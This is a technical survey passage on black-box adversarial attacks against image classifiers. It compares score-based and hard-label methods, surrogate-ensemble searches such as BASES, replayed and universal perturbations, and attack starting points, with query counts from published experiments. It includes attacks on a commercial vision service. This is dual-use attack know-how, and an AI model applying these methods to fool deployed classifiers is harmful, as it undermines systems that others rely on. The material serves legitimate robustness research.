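Random search doesn't use a gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the model with it, and keeps it if the margin falls. Square Attack was the best random search among the score-based methods that Zheng and colleagues tested. Each of its proposals changes the pixels in a square patch as far as the ℓ∞ budget allows.

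Such a search makes little use of the scores' precision, because for each query the attacker only needs to know whether the new image is better than the old one. Hard-label attackers can get the same kind of yes-or-no answer, but only at the decision boundary, whereas a score-based attacker can get it anywhere, including right next to the original image.

An untargeted attacker doesn't need a full list of scores. Suya and colleagues note that most score-based attacks use only the true class's score in this case, and a service that returns its top label with a confidence value reveals that score until the attack succeeds. Untargeted attackers therefore lose little until the service hides the confidence value too. In a targeted attack, the target class usually starts outside the top few, so a service that returns only the top few scores already hides the one the attacker needs.

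### Score-based attacks with a surrogate

Several score-based attacks use surrogates to avoid searching all the pixel values. Cai and colleagues compared four of these attacks with their own method, which reweights an ensemble of surrogates.

- **P-RGF** estimates the victim's gradient from a surrogate's gradient plus random directions from a smaller space.
- **TREMBA** trains a network on surrogates to generate perturbations, then searches over the short list of numbers that this network takes as input.
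- **ODS** picks random directions in a surrogate's outputs and uses the surrogate to convert them into changes to the image.
- **GFCS** tries the surrogates' gradient directions and falls back on ODS when they fail.

The table gives their 2022 results against VGG-19, an older ImageNet network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and at most 500 queries per image.

| Method | Size of search space | Untargeted: average queries (success rate) | Targeted: average queries (success rate) |
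|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 7,500 | 156 (93.5%) | almost no successes |
| ODS | 1,000 | 38 (99.9%) | 261 (49.0%) |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 14 (100.0%) | 101 (89.1%) |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 2.4 (99.7%) | 92 (89.2%) |

The results on two other networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, were similar. For untargeted attacks, P-RGF needed 164 queries on DenseNet-121 and 166 on ResNeXt-50, and GFCS needed 16 and 15.

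These averages seem to leave out the failures. If Cai and colleagues had counted each failed ODS run as 500 queries, the spread around the targeted average would be about twice what they report. The average of 261 queries therefore describes only the easier half of the images. TREMBA's average is 2.4 queries, so it must have fooled VGG-19 within three queries on more than half of the images. A count that low mainly measures how well the perturbations transfer, because the attack has hardly used the victim's scores.

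P-RGF does far better in BlackboxBench, where Zheng and colleagues rank it close to the best score-based attack for both targeted and untargeted goals. The 500-query limit probably explains much of the difference, since P-RGF still has to estimate gradients and has few queries for doing so. Cai and colleagues mention that TREMBA and GFCS were originally tested with limits of 10,000 and 50,000 queries.

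Suya and colleagues used surrogates in a much simpler way. They computed perturbations on four surrogates, tried them on the victim, and ran Square Attack only on the images where they failed. This hybrid succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries. Square Attack alone needed 2,317, and ODS-RGF, a more elaborate method with the same four surrogates, needed 1,242 and succeeded on 97.7% of images. Because much of the saving comes from the surrogates, Square Attack's 2,317 is a fairer baseline for the value of scores than a count of 14 or 117.

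### One classifier, three kinds of answer

Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and showed the attacker fewer of its scores in each successive setting. They chose the target classes at random and set an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. They used 1,000 images, but only 100 for the label-only attack.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
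|---|---|---|
| Every class's probability | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label | 90% | 2.7 million |

Going from full scores to labels multiplied the median by about 234. The middle row makes it possible to split this factor in two.

An attacker who sees only the top label's probability can't start at the original image, because the target class isn't the top label there. They start from a picture of the target class and clip it to within 0.5 of the original in every pixel value. They then alternate between shrinking the permitted distance from the original and using NES to raise the target's probability. Each time, they shrink the distance as far as they can without losing the target label, and raising the probability makes room for more shrinking. The attacker still receives a probability with each query, so the increase from 11,550 to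 49,624 queries, a factor of 4.3, comes mainly from having to start with the target as the top label and keep it there.

The label-only attack follows the same plan but replaces each probability with a substitute score. To get this score, the attacker queries 50 random points very close to the image and counts how many still receive the target label. Nearly all of them do if the image is deep inside the target region, but many don't if it is near the edge. Each score takes 50 queries, so one would expect the attack to need about 50 times as many queries as the version with probabilities, and the median is 54 times as high.

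Nearly all the extra queries in the last step therefore go to rebuilding a score from labels, which later attackers stopped doing. HopSkipJump, which uses each label directly, brought at least half of its targeted ResNet-50 images within the usual ℓ2 budget in 20,000 queries. The comparison is rough because the network and norm differ, but 20,000 is less than a hundredth of 2.7 million, so the factor of 234 describes hard-label attacks as they were in 2018.

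The version with partial scores also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of a dog and turned it into a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with 91% confidence. They doubled the perturbation budget to 0.1 for this attack.

### What a sign loses

In the two-value example, both trial steps lowered the margin, but the first lowered it seven times as much as the second. An attacker who knows only that both steps lowered it gives them equal weight and gets (0.6, 0.8) + (0.8, −0.6) = (1.4, 0.2). The cosine of the angle between this estimate and the correct direction, (1, 1), is 0.8, so the estimate is off by 37 degrees.

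In high dimensions, the loss is about the same on average. Suppose the attacker tries q random directions, all perpendicular to one another, in an image with d values. A full set of d perpendicular directions would share out the gradient's squared length among them, and q random ones hold q/d of it on average. Exact differences recover all of that share, so the expected squared alignment is

q/d.

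With signs, Ma and colleagues prove that it is

(2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d.

The factor 2/π, about 0.64, appears because the gradient's components along random directions are close to normally distributed with mean zero. For that distribution, the square of the average absolute value is 2/π times the average square. The loss from missing scores would be larger if a few components were much larger than the rest, but components along random directions in a large image rarely differ that much.

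For 200 directions in a 224 by 224 image, the square roots of these two values are 0.036 and 0.029, the alignments given earlier. The attacker needs 314 signs to match the alignment of 200 exact differences, which is π/2, or about 1.6, times as many queries.

Even this overstates the disadvantage compared with NES. An attacker using NES sends two queries per direction, so 200 queries cover only 100 directions and give an expected squared alignment of 100/d. The same number of sign queries gives about 128/d. (An attacker with scores could measure one side of each direction and reuse a single query at the starting point, which would put them ahead again.)

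The two attackers estimate different gradients, however. An attacker with scores estimates how the margin changes with the pixels, usually at or near the original image, while an attacker using a ray search estimates how the distance to the boundary, g(θ), changes with the direction θ. The formulas describe how well q samples estimate either gradient, but not how useful that gradient is to the attacker.

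The two gradients are still closely linked. Ma and colleagues prove that at a boundary point, the gradient of g(θ) is proportional to the gradient of the margin with respect to the direction, with the distance held fixed. If the margin's gradient were the same everywhere, a hard-label attacker could measure it at any point on the boundary and use it at the original image.

### Where the remaining queries go

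In that ideal case, suppose the boundary is perfectly flat and 1 unit from the original, with the usual ℓ2 budget of √(0.001 d). A step as long as the budget crosses the boundary if its squared alignment is at least 1/(0.001 d). With exact differences, this takes 1,000 directions, whatever the size of the image. With only the signs that labels give, it takes about 1,570, plus the queries needed to find one point on the boundary. Hiding the scores would therefore increase the number of queries by little more than half on a flat boundary.

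A hard-label attacker's first adversarial image may be dozens or hundreds of units from the original. Because real decision boundaries curve, the direction that crosses the boundary there can be very different from the one that crosses it near the original, so the attacker has to move closer and estimate the direction again, often many times. A score-based attacker also re-estimates the gradient repeatedly, but makes every estimate in the region where the final image has to be.

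Binary searches take only about a tenth of the queries in HopSkipJump's first ten rounds, and nearly all the rest go to estimating directions. In a ray search, the attacker also uses queries to try out step sizes.

The starting image seems to matter more, because it affects how many rounds the attacker needs. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, an attacker who could see a probability still needed 4.3 times as many queries when starting in the target region, which is some evidence for this. But that figure comes from one method on one network, and it includes the queries spent keeping the target label on top throughout. It also applies only to targeted attacks. For an untargeted attack, a noisy copy of the original is often a good enough start.

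### Comparing the two kinds of count

The obvious way to find out is to run both kinds of attack on the same victims and compare the query counts. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues ran 13 hard-label and 16 score-based attacks on the same networks and sets of images. Their overview gives the success rate and average number of queries for every attack. But when they vary the number of queries, they plot the success rate for score-based attacks and the mean squared change to the image for hard-label attacks, where every image is adversarial from the start.

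They also vary the perturbation budget, but only for score-based attacks. On ResNet-50, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. At 32/255, NES reached 79% and all the others reached 100%. A query count for a score-based attack is therefore hard to interpret without the perturbation budget.

The averages can also mislead because Zheng and colleagues count queries only for successful attacks. A method that fails on difficult images can therefore appear to need fewer queries than one that eventually succeeds on them. Their image-by-image results also leave out images for which a hard-label attack found no starting point. For score-based attacks, they record zero queries for images that fail at the start, presumably because the network already misclassifies them.

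Whether or not the attacker sees scores, images far from the boundary take more queries, and so do newer networks. For most attacks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The small counts from 2022 against VGG-19 may therefore make score-based attacks look somewhat more efficient than they are.

HopSkipJump's query counts can easily produce a misleading ratio. On Inception-v4, Ma and colleagues report a mean ℓ2 distortion of 44.5 after 2,000 queries and 11.7 after 10,000. The distortion budget for a 299 by 299 image is 16.4. Xu and colleagues' figure of 17.92 after 6,000 queries falls between these results, so the mean probably drops below the budget between 6,000 and 7,000 queries. Dividing 6,500 by GFCS's 14 queries would suggest that an attack needs 460 times as many queries with labels alone as with scores, while dividing by P-RGF's 156 would suggest 42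 times as many.

Neither ratio isolates how many queries the scores save, because the attacks also differ in other ways. GFCS and P-RGF have surrogates, while HopSkipJump has none. They attacked smaller images on a different network, under an ℓ∞ budget that permits ℓ2 changes of up to 24.3. Their counts stop at the first success on each image, while HopSkipJump keeps shrinking every perturbation until its queries run out. A few difficult images can also keep the mean distortion above the budget long after most of the others have fallen below it.

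Suya and colleagues compare success rates at a single query limit, which avoids the problem with means. They report that with 10,000 queries, the best hard-label attack succeeds 20% of the time, while attacks with full scores almost always succeed. The figures appear in a discussion of targeted attacks, and Suya and colleagues don't say whether both come from the same victim models. The comparison is good evidence of a large gap at that limit, but it doesn't give a ratio of queries, because we don't know how many more the hard-label attack would need to catch up.

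The gap is probably much smaller for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues say that score-based attacks without surrogates can find many adversarial examples in fewer than 100 queries, and HopSkipJump brings at least half of its ResNet-50 images within the ℓ2 budget in 1,000 queries. These figures suggest a factor of roughly ten, though this comparison also mixes different norms and victim models.

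## Replaying perturbations prepared on other models

An attacker who already has a finished perturbation needs only a label from the victim model. They add the perturbation to the image, submit the result and read the label. If it is a label they want, the attack has succeeded with a single query, and if it isn't, they can try a different perturbation. Hiding the scores does not prevent this, because the label alone shows whether the attempt worked. Scores are useful only when the attacker wants to learn from a failed attempt before choosing the next perturbation.

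Attackers can reuse perturbations across victims or across images. They can alter one photograph using surrogate models and send it to any number of other networks, or they can add the same pattern to every photograph. A pattern that works on most photographs is called a universal perturbation.

### One pattern for many images

*Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (2018) defines a universal perturbation in the hard-label setting as the smallest v for which

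P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ p,

where f(x) is the victim's label for x, and x is a random natural image. With p = 0.8, adding v has to change the label of at least four images in five.

Finding v from labels alone is expensive because nobody can compute this probability directly. The attacker has to add v to a sample of images and count how many labels change. If v fools about half of all images, a sample of 100 gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 100 queries are far too few to show that a small adjustment to v has gained one point. (Testing both versions of v on the same images helps, but the attacker still needs many images.)

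*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) proposes a way of doing this, called DUAttack. The attacker builds v on the victim itself, using the labels it returns for a set of images to decide which way to change v. The directions come from an orthogonal matrix, so they are perpendicular to one another and one step doesn't undo the last. The attacker also uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The goal is a pattern that also fools the victim on most images outside the original set. Attackers can instead compute v on a substitute model and rely on transfer.

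The number of queries per image then depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter. Suppose v took 100,000 queries to build. Spread over 100 images, that is 1,000 queries each, about as many as HopSkipJump needed to bring half of its untargeted ResNet-50 images within the usual ℓ2 budget. Spread over 100,000 images, it is one query each, plus one to check the result.

Building a universal perturbation on surrogates takes no queries to the target, and the attacker may be able to use an existing one. The code for *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) includes an open-source collection of universal perturbations for attacking CLIP models. On the model it was made for, a universal perturbation can't do better than the best perturbation for each image under the same budget, but it might transfer to other models just as well. However, the main hard-label experiment with replayed perturbations used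 ones made for individual images.

### Searching over surrogates instead of pixels

A perturbation computed on a single network may exploit peculiarities of that network, so attackers often compute it on several surrogate networks at once. Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, divide the error of such an attack into a constant and two terms that the attacker can influence, which are how strongly the perturbation fools the surrogates and how diverse the surrogates are.

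The attack from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, BASES for short, also adapts the mixture of surrogates to the victim. Cai and colleagues give each of N surrogates a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a given set of weights, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that minimises

w₁L₁(x + δ) + w₂L₂(x + δ) + … + w_N L_N(x + δ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on surrogate i, which in a targeted attack is low when that surrogate assigns the image to the target class. The attacker has all the surrogates in full, so they can differentiate this sum. They change the pixels a little in the direction that lowers it, pull δ back if it has left the budget, and repeat. This inner optimisation takes no queries, and it produces one finished perturbation for each set of weights.

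The outer search looks for weights that suit the victim:

1. Set every weight to 1/N, compute the perturbation and query the victim. Stop if the attack succeeds.
2. Pick one surrogate. Make one version of the weights with its weight raised by a fixed step and another with it lowered, and rescale both so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute a perturbation for each version and query the victim with both. Stop if either succeeds.
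4. Otherwise, compare the victim's loss for the old weights and the two new versions, keep the version with the lowest loss, and move on to another surrogate.

With 20 surrogates, the attacker searches over 20 weights instead of 150,528 pixel values. Trying every weight once takes 41 queries, and Cai and colleagues allow at most 50.

Only step 4 needs scores. Suppose the original is the cat from the first section, the target is "fox", and the victim responds like this:

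| Weights | Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | cat |
| One weight raised | 0.62, 0.12, 0.26 | cat |
| The same weight lowered | 0.86, 0.09, 0.05 | cat |

An attacker who can see scores keeps the raised weight because it made "fox" more likely, but one who sees only labels gets "cat" all three times and has no basis for choosing.

Cai and colleagues took their 20 surrogates from Torchvision, a public library of trained vision models. The table shows average query counts and success rates for attacks with access to scores and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

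| Victim | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.8 (93.2%) | 1.2 (99.7%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.7 (98.9%) | 1.1 (99.7%) |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.8 (99.0%) | 1.2 (100.0%) |

The other four attacks in the comparison each averaged at least 92 queries for targeted attacks on VGG-19. All the averages, including those for BASES, leave out failures. If we count 50 queries for each of the 6.8% of images that failed on VGG-19, BASES averaged about 6 queries per image, which is still very few.

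The scores contribute almost nothing to the untargeted results. An average of 1.2 queries means that at least 80% of the successful attacks took only one, since the rest took at least two. The first query uses equal weights, so an attacker who sees only labels would send the same image and succeed just as often with it.

Targeted attacks depend more on later queries. In a test on 100 images, 54% of the targeted attacks on VGG-19 succeeded at the first query and 96% within 50. Some of this gain may come from better weights, but each change of weights also gives the attacker two more attempts.

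### Rehearsing on a surrogate victim

Every query in BASES is a complete attempt to fool a network, so the attacker can save it and send it to another one. Most queries in a search like HopSkipJump are not worth reusing, because they are tiny probes that only give information about the network being queried. Zheng and colleagues group BASES with attacks such as Subspace Attack, which also combines surrogates with queries but uses surrogate gradients to choose search directions on the victim.

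For the hard-label version, Cai and colleagues run the weight search on a surrogate victim, a network that the attacker holds. The surrogate provides all the scores that step 4 requires. The attacker keeps changing the weights even after the attack on the surrogate succeeds, and stores every perturbation. The attacker then sends the stored perturbations to the real victim in the order they were produced, until one works or the list runs out.

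They used VGG-19 as the surrogate victim with the same 20 surrogates, and ran targeted attacks on 100 images against six networks. The list probably held 50 perturbations per image, since that is their usual limit and their graph ends before 100 queries.

| Real victim | Relatives among the 20 surrogates | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | nearly 100% |
| MobileNet-V2 | MobileNet-V3-Small | nearly 100% |
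| EfficientNet-B2 | EfficientNet-B0, EfficientNet-B4 | nearly 100% |
| RegNet-X-8 | RegNet-X-400, RegNet-Y-400 | nearly 100% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | ConvNeXt-Small | nearly 100% |
| ViT-L-16 | ViT-B-16 | 18% at the first query, 63% by the end |

For the first five networks, replaying the list takes far fewer queries than HopSkipJump. After 5,000 queries, 100 times as many as the whole list takes, HopSkipJump's targeted attacks on ResNet-50 still had a median ℓ2 distance of 38.79. An ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 permits an ℓ2 distance of at most 24.3, so even by that generous standard, HopSkipJump had failed on at least half of its images. The networks and norms differ, but those differences would have to matter a great deal to account for such a large gap.

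ViT-L-16 is a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Cai and colleagues attribute its resistance to how little it resembles most of the surrogates. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports a similar gap for ordinary transfer from four surrogates, with success rates of 78.9% on VGG-19 and 29.9% on ViT-B.

### What 63% means

Cai and colleagues describe the rise from 18% to 63% as a 250% improvement. Comparing the result with what 50 attempts should achieve is more informative.

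If every perturbation had an independent 18% chance of working on every image, the share of images fooled after n attempts would be

1 − 0.82ⁿ.

This gives success on 63% of images after five attempts, 86% after ten, and all but about one in 20,000 after fifty. In the experiment, all 50 stored perturbations failed on 37 of the 100 images. By this measure, they were about as effective as five independent ones.

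The first perturbation failed on 82 images, and the other 49 worked on 45 of those. If the 82 images were all equally difficult, each later attempt worked on only about 1.6% of the images still left, compared with 18% for the first.

With only 100 images, these percentages are imprecise. The true rate for the first attempt could plausibly be from about 12% to 27%. But even at 12%, fifty independent attempts would fool 99.8% of images, so chance can't account for the shortfall.

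One likely reason is that the stored perturbations resemble one another. At each step, the attacker changes only one of 20 weights and keeps the same image and surrogates. In the published pseudocode, the inner optimisation also starts from the current perturbation, not from zero. If a perturbation fails on ViT-L-16, a slightly revised copy will probably fail too.

Differences between images could also produce these figures, however. Suppose ViT-L-16 classifies 37 of the 100 images so firmly that no perturbation in the list can move them to the target class, while each attempt has an independent 28.6% chance on the other 63. The first attempt then succeeds on 18 images on average, and fifty attempts succeed on practically all 63. The success rate would rise from 18% to 63% no matter how much the stored perturbations differed from one another.

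Both explanations are probably partly right, and the attacker's best response depends on how much each contributes. If the perturbations are too similar, the attacker can build a more varied list, perhaps by rehearsing on several surrogate victims or by using different surrogates for different parts of the list. If some images are too hard, a longer list made in the same way won't help. To tell the two apart, one would have to record which perturbations fool which images, then retry the surviving images with a list from a different ensemble.

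### Whether guiding the weights helps

In the hard-label experiment, the attacker adjusted the weights to suit VGG-19 and then attacked other networks. The attack still succeeded almost every time on five of them, at least as often as it did on VGG-19 when the attacker used VGG-19's scores. Adjusting the weights may therefore have mattered little, and the attack may work because of the ensemble and the repeated attempts.

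*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested this for ensemble attacks in general, in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The benchmark includes baselines that don't use the victim's answers to improve the attack. In one of them, called the naive average, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and queries the victim only to check whether the attack has succeeded. Brau and colleagues found that adjusting the weights never improved on this baseline, and concluded that using queries to refine the attack brings little or no benefit, which contradicts the claims of earlier papers.

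In the BASES paper, Cai and colleagues also ran the search with the exact gradient of the victim's loss, which shows how to adjust all the weights at once. This did about as well as changing one weight at a time. They take this as a sign that their simple search is as good as the exact method, but it could equally mean that the choice of weights makes little difference once the ensemble is large.

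A hard-label attacker can use the naive average, because it needs only the label from the victim. If it really does match or beat the attacks that use scores, then hiding the scores barely hinders an attacker with good surrogates. The attacker wouldn't need a surrogate victim either, since it is used only to guide the weights.

The same benchmark makes it much less certain that the attacker will have good surrogates. Brau and colleagues report that transfer works well when the surrogates resemble the victim, but success drops sharply when they come from a different family of networks from the victim. They attribute most of these attacks' claimed gains to this similarity rather than to their design.

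The BASES experiments are at the favourable end, because all six hard-label victims and all three victims in the score-based tests have close relatives among the surrogates. These relatives also make the evidence on ensemble size harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues found targeted attacks difficult with 4 surrogates, but reached 98% success on DenseNet-121 with 10 and 100% with 20. The ensemble of 4 has no DenseNet, while the ensemble of 10 includes DenseNet-161, so the improvement could come from having more surrogates or from having that one.

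Twenty surrogates is also unusually many. Of the eight attacks that Brau and colleagues list, six use 3 or 4, and DSWEA, published in 2025, uses 10. They also list two other successors to BASES, GAA and DSA, both from 2024. They say that current methods did worse than the baselines in every scenario, so the newer attacks don't seem to have solved the problem.

### Computation and training data

Replaying perturbations reduces the number of queries but takes more computing time. With 20 surrogates, Cai and colleagues needed about 18 seconds to compute one perturbation on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018, compared with 2.4 seconds for 4 surrogates and 9.6 for 10. At 18 seconds each, a full list of 50 takes about 15 minutes for one image and one target class, and lists for 1,000 images would take more than ten days on the same card. An attacker can avoid much of this computation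 by sending each perturbation as soon as it is ready and stopping when one works. Preparing the whole list in advance makes sense if the attacker expects to have access to the victim only briefly.

Later work has reduced the time and memory that ensembles need. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* proposes an attack that selects a few surrogates at each step of the optimisation instead of using them all. With two of the four surrogates per step, its average success rate on eight victims was 44.4%, compared with 45.2% for the full ensemble. Computing time fell from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and memory from 18.4 to 11.2 gigabytes.

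Better optimisation can also make the first attempt more likely to work. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports a test with four VGG networks as surrogates. Its method fooled ResNet-152 81.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a method from 2021. On DenseNet-121, the rates were 94.5% and 71.4%. These gains come entirely from work on the surrogates, so an attacker who sees only the target's labels can get them too.

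A more serious limitation of the BASES result is that the surrogates, the surrogate victim and the six real victims were all trained on ImageNet, and therefore also share the same thousand classes. In a targeted attack, the attacker has to optimise towards the target class on the surrogates, which can't be done directly if no surrogate has that class. The paper's only test on a victim with unknown training data, Google Cloud Vision, was untargeted.

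Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the attack needs a diverse ensemble, and that this may be hard to assemble for tasks other than image classification. In a follow-up from the same group, *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) address two of these tasks, object detection and segmentation (marking out the region each object occupies). They found that normalising the weights of the individual surrogates was critical. This is plausible, since a detector whose loss is typically 50 would otherwise outweigh one whose loss is typically 0.5. They also produced single perturbations that could be reused across victims, fooling several detection and segmentation models at once.

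The hard-label experiment is a single test on 100 images, and nobody seems to have repeated it. The instructions Cai and colleagues published with their code cover the score-based search, the version with exact gradients and the test on Google Cloud Vision, but not the hard-label replay.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) independently tested BASES on much tougher victims that had undergone adversarial training, a defence in which networks learn from adversarial examples. It used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a quarter of the one in the original BASES paper, and counted any change of label as a success. BASES succeeded only 1.26% of the time against the most robust models.

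The smaller budget probably explains some of this, but not all. LGV, a strong transfer attack in the same study, succeeded 87.39% of the time against a victim without such a defence and 2.17% of the time against an adversarially trained network from 2020. Djilani and colleagues then gave the attacker adversarially trained surrogates, which are as easy to download as ordinary ones. BASES's success rate against the most robust models rose to only 12.55%. Across all the attacks and victims they tested, robust surrogates added an average of 6.49 percentage points.

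## Starting or steering a search with a surrogate

A perturbation that fools a surrogate but not the victim often points in a useful direction but stops short of the victim's decision boundary. The attacker can start a search in that direction. They can also use the surrogate's gradient throughout the search to choose which changes to try next. Both methods take many more queries than a successful replay, but they can work on images where every replay fails.

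### Extending a failed perturbation

In the earlier example of an image with two values, the original is at (0, 0) and the victim returns a wrong label wherever the values add up to 10 or more. Suppose the attacker uses a surrogate to compute the perturbation (4.8, 3.6), which is 6 units long. Its values add up to only 8.4, so the victim returns the original label.

The attacker keeps the direction and doubles the length to 12 units, where the label is wrong. A binary search with four more queries then places the boundary between 7.125 and 7.5 units. The exact distance to the boundary in this direction is 7.14, close to the minimum of 7.07. A search that started along (1, 0) would begin at 10.

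Starting from a transferred perturbation works less well in a targeted attack, because lengthening the perturbation may move the image into some other wrong class and never the target. Ma and colleagues use a transferred start only for untargeted attacks, and start targeted ones from an image of the target class.

### How long the head start lasts

Ma and colleagues tested the transferred start with two ray searches, Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT, which also use the surrogate's gradient at every later step. They computed this start with projected gradient descent (PGD), the same method BASES uses, which takes small gradient steps within a budget. For the ordinary start, they tried 100 random directions and kept the one with the smallest distortion.

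The table shows mean ℓ2 distortions over 1,000 images. The surrogate was Inception-ResNet-v2 for the victim Inception-v4, and ResNet-50 for ViT, a vision transformer.

| Victim | Search | 2,000 queries, random start | 2,000 queries, transferred start | 10,000 queries, random start | 10,000 queries, transferred start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | Prior-OPT | 18.1 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
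| Inception-v4 | Prior-Sign-OPT | 42.4 | 15.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| ViT | Prior-OPT | 22.7 | 17.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| ViT | Prior-Sign-OPT | 28.0 | 18.4 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

After 2,000 queries, the transferred start gives a lower mean than the random start in every row. On Inception-v4, both searches average below the usual budget of 16.4 with the transferred start, but still above it with a random start. After 10,000 queries, all the means are far below the budget, so the remaining differences matter mainly to an attacker who wants the smallest possible change. By then, the transferred start is slightly worse than the random start for Prior-OPT on Inception-v4.

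The advantage probably fades because the start and the later steps rely on the same surrogate. An attacker who begins in a random direction and then uses the surrogate's gradient at each step soon gets much of the information that a transferred start provides. If this is right, the advantage should last longer in a search that relies less on the gradient. The results for Prior-Sign-OPT, which gives the surrogate's gradient no more weight than a random direction, fit this explanation. On Inception-v4, the transferred start lowers Prior-Sign-OPT's distortion by 64% after 2,000 queries and by 17% after 10,000. On ViT, the reductions are 34% and 11%, compared with 22% and 4% for Prior-OPT.

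This doesn't explain why Prior-OPT ends up worse on Inception-v4. A ray search can settle on a direction that no small turn improves, even though a much better one exists. Starting from the direction that suits the surrogate may lead to a slightly worse stopping point than starting from the best of 100 random directions, but a gap of half a unit on one victim model is weak evidence for that.

### A good start followed by an ordinary search

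Cai and colleagues tested attacks that use surrogates only at the start. They ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-121 with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. A perturbation computed on their equally weighted surrogate ensemble fooled DenseNet-121 immediately on 75.5% of images. For the rest, they ran Square Attack from the failed perturbation for up to 500 queries.

Square Attack succeeded on 33.9% of these images, with an average of 238 queries, and raised the overall success rate to 83.8%. BASES, in which the attacker keeps using the surrogates, reached about 99% with fewer than two queries per success. Cai and colleagues report an average of 24.5 queries for the combination with Square Attack, but this excludes failures. If we count each failure as 500 queries, the average is about 100.

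Cai and colleagues conclude that searching over all the pixels loses the advantage of the starting point. They may be right, but the images left for Square Attack were also the hardest, and 500 queries is a low limit for a method that averaged 2,317 in tests by Suya and colleagues. The experiment also doesn't show how much the failed perturbation helped, because it had no matching run from the unaltered images.

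A hard-label attacker would probably do worse than Square Attack when starting from the same failed perturbation. Square Attack can stay within the budget and use the victim's scores to check whether each change helps. An attacker who sees only labels gets the original class back, so they have to extend the perturbation beyond the budget and then reduce it until it fits.

### Starts that need no surrogate

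Some starting points improve on random noise by using general knowledge of images. Noise drawn independently for each pixel is mostly fine grain, which many defences filter out. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) instead used Perlin noise, a smooth, cloudy pattern that computer artists use for textures.

They compared independent noise with Perlin noise in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a contest that allowed attackers 1,000 queries per image against its five most robust classifiers. They added random noise of a fixed size to the image, and whenever this changed the label, they tried a smaller size. The median ℓ2 distance was 11.15 with independent noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise. This was enough for a place in the top ten of the untargeted track.

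*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, published in January 2026, describes DPAttack, which adapts the pattern to each image. The attacker divides the original image into blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth to fine. The attacker then draws a new random set of waves, using the strengths of the original waves and what is known about how sensitive classifiers are to each frequency. Converting the new waves back into pixels gives the first direction. These steps run on the attacker's computer, so they take no queries.

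The paper proves that such a start is, on average, better aligned with the signs of the true gradient than a random one. In its experiments, such a start was also closer to the decision boundary. The alignment can be rough, since earlier work on a score-based attack found that getting the signs right for the largest 20–30% of the gradient's entries was enough for success rates above 70%.

The search has to suit its starting pattern. The equal blocks used by RayS and ADBA would cut across the pattern's smooth regions, so DPAttack keeps these regions together when it flips signs.

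A smooth pattern may push an image out of its class, but it gives no indication of how to reach one particular class. GuidedRay, published in September 2026, addresses this with pictures of the target class that the attacker already has. Yuan and colleagues build each starting direction in three steps:

1. **Alter a reference picture.** Take a picture that the victim assigns to the target class, and add noise, rotate it, crop it or change its colours.
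2. **Keep only the signs.** Set each entry of the direction to +1 if the altered picture is brighter there than the original image, and to −1 if it is darker.
3. **Test once.** Query the point along this direction that is as far from the original, in ℓ2 distance, as the altered picture is. If the victim returns the target class, keep the direction. Otherwise, discard it and alter a picture again.

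Once a direction passes, the attacker finds the boundary by binary search and improves the direction with RayS's block flips.

Step 2 discards the size of each difference, so the ray usually misses the reference picture and may never reach the target class. Yuan and colleagues scanned 200 distances along such rays on ImageNet, using unaltered reference pictures, and found the target class on 10.1% of the rays. This is about 20 times the rate for pictures of unrelated classes, but the attacker still has to try many directions.

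The directions also have to differ from one another. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions that closely resembled a first direction with sets that differed from it much more. Individual directions reached the target class 38% of the time in the similar sets and 40% in the varied ones. But only 73% of the similar sets contained at least one direction that worked, compared with 98% of the varied sets.

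The table shows success rates for targeted attacks on DenseNet-121, with HopSkipJump starting from the same single reference picture that GuidedRay receives.

| Method | Reference pictures | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1 | 15.0% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| GuidedRay | 1 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay | 10 | 31.3% | 43.3% | 71.4% |
| GuidedRay | 30 | 36.2% | 50.9% | 77.4% |

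With one picture, GuidedRay is only slightly ahead. Extra pictures help it far more, though HopSkipJump might also improve if the attacker could choose the best of 30 starting points. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.2, or 51 of 255 brightness steps, more than three times the common limit of 16. We therefore can't infer much from these rates about how well the attacks work when the changes must be hard to see.

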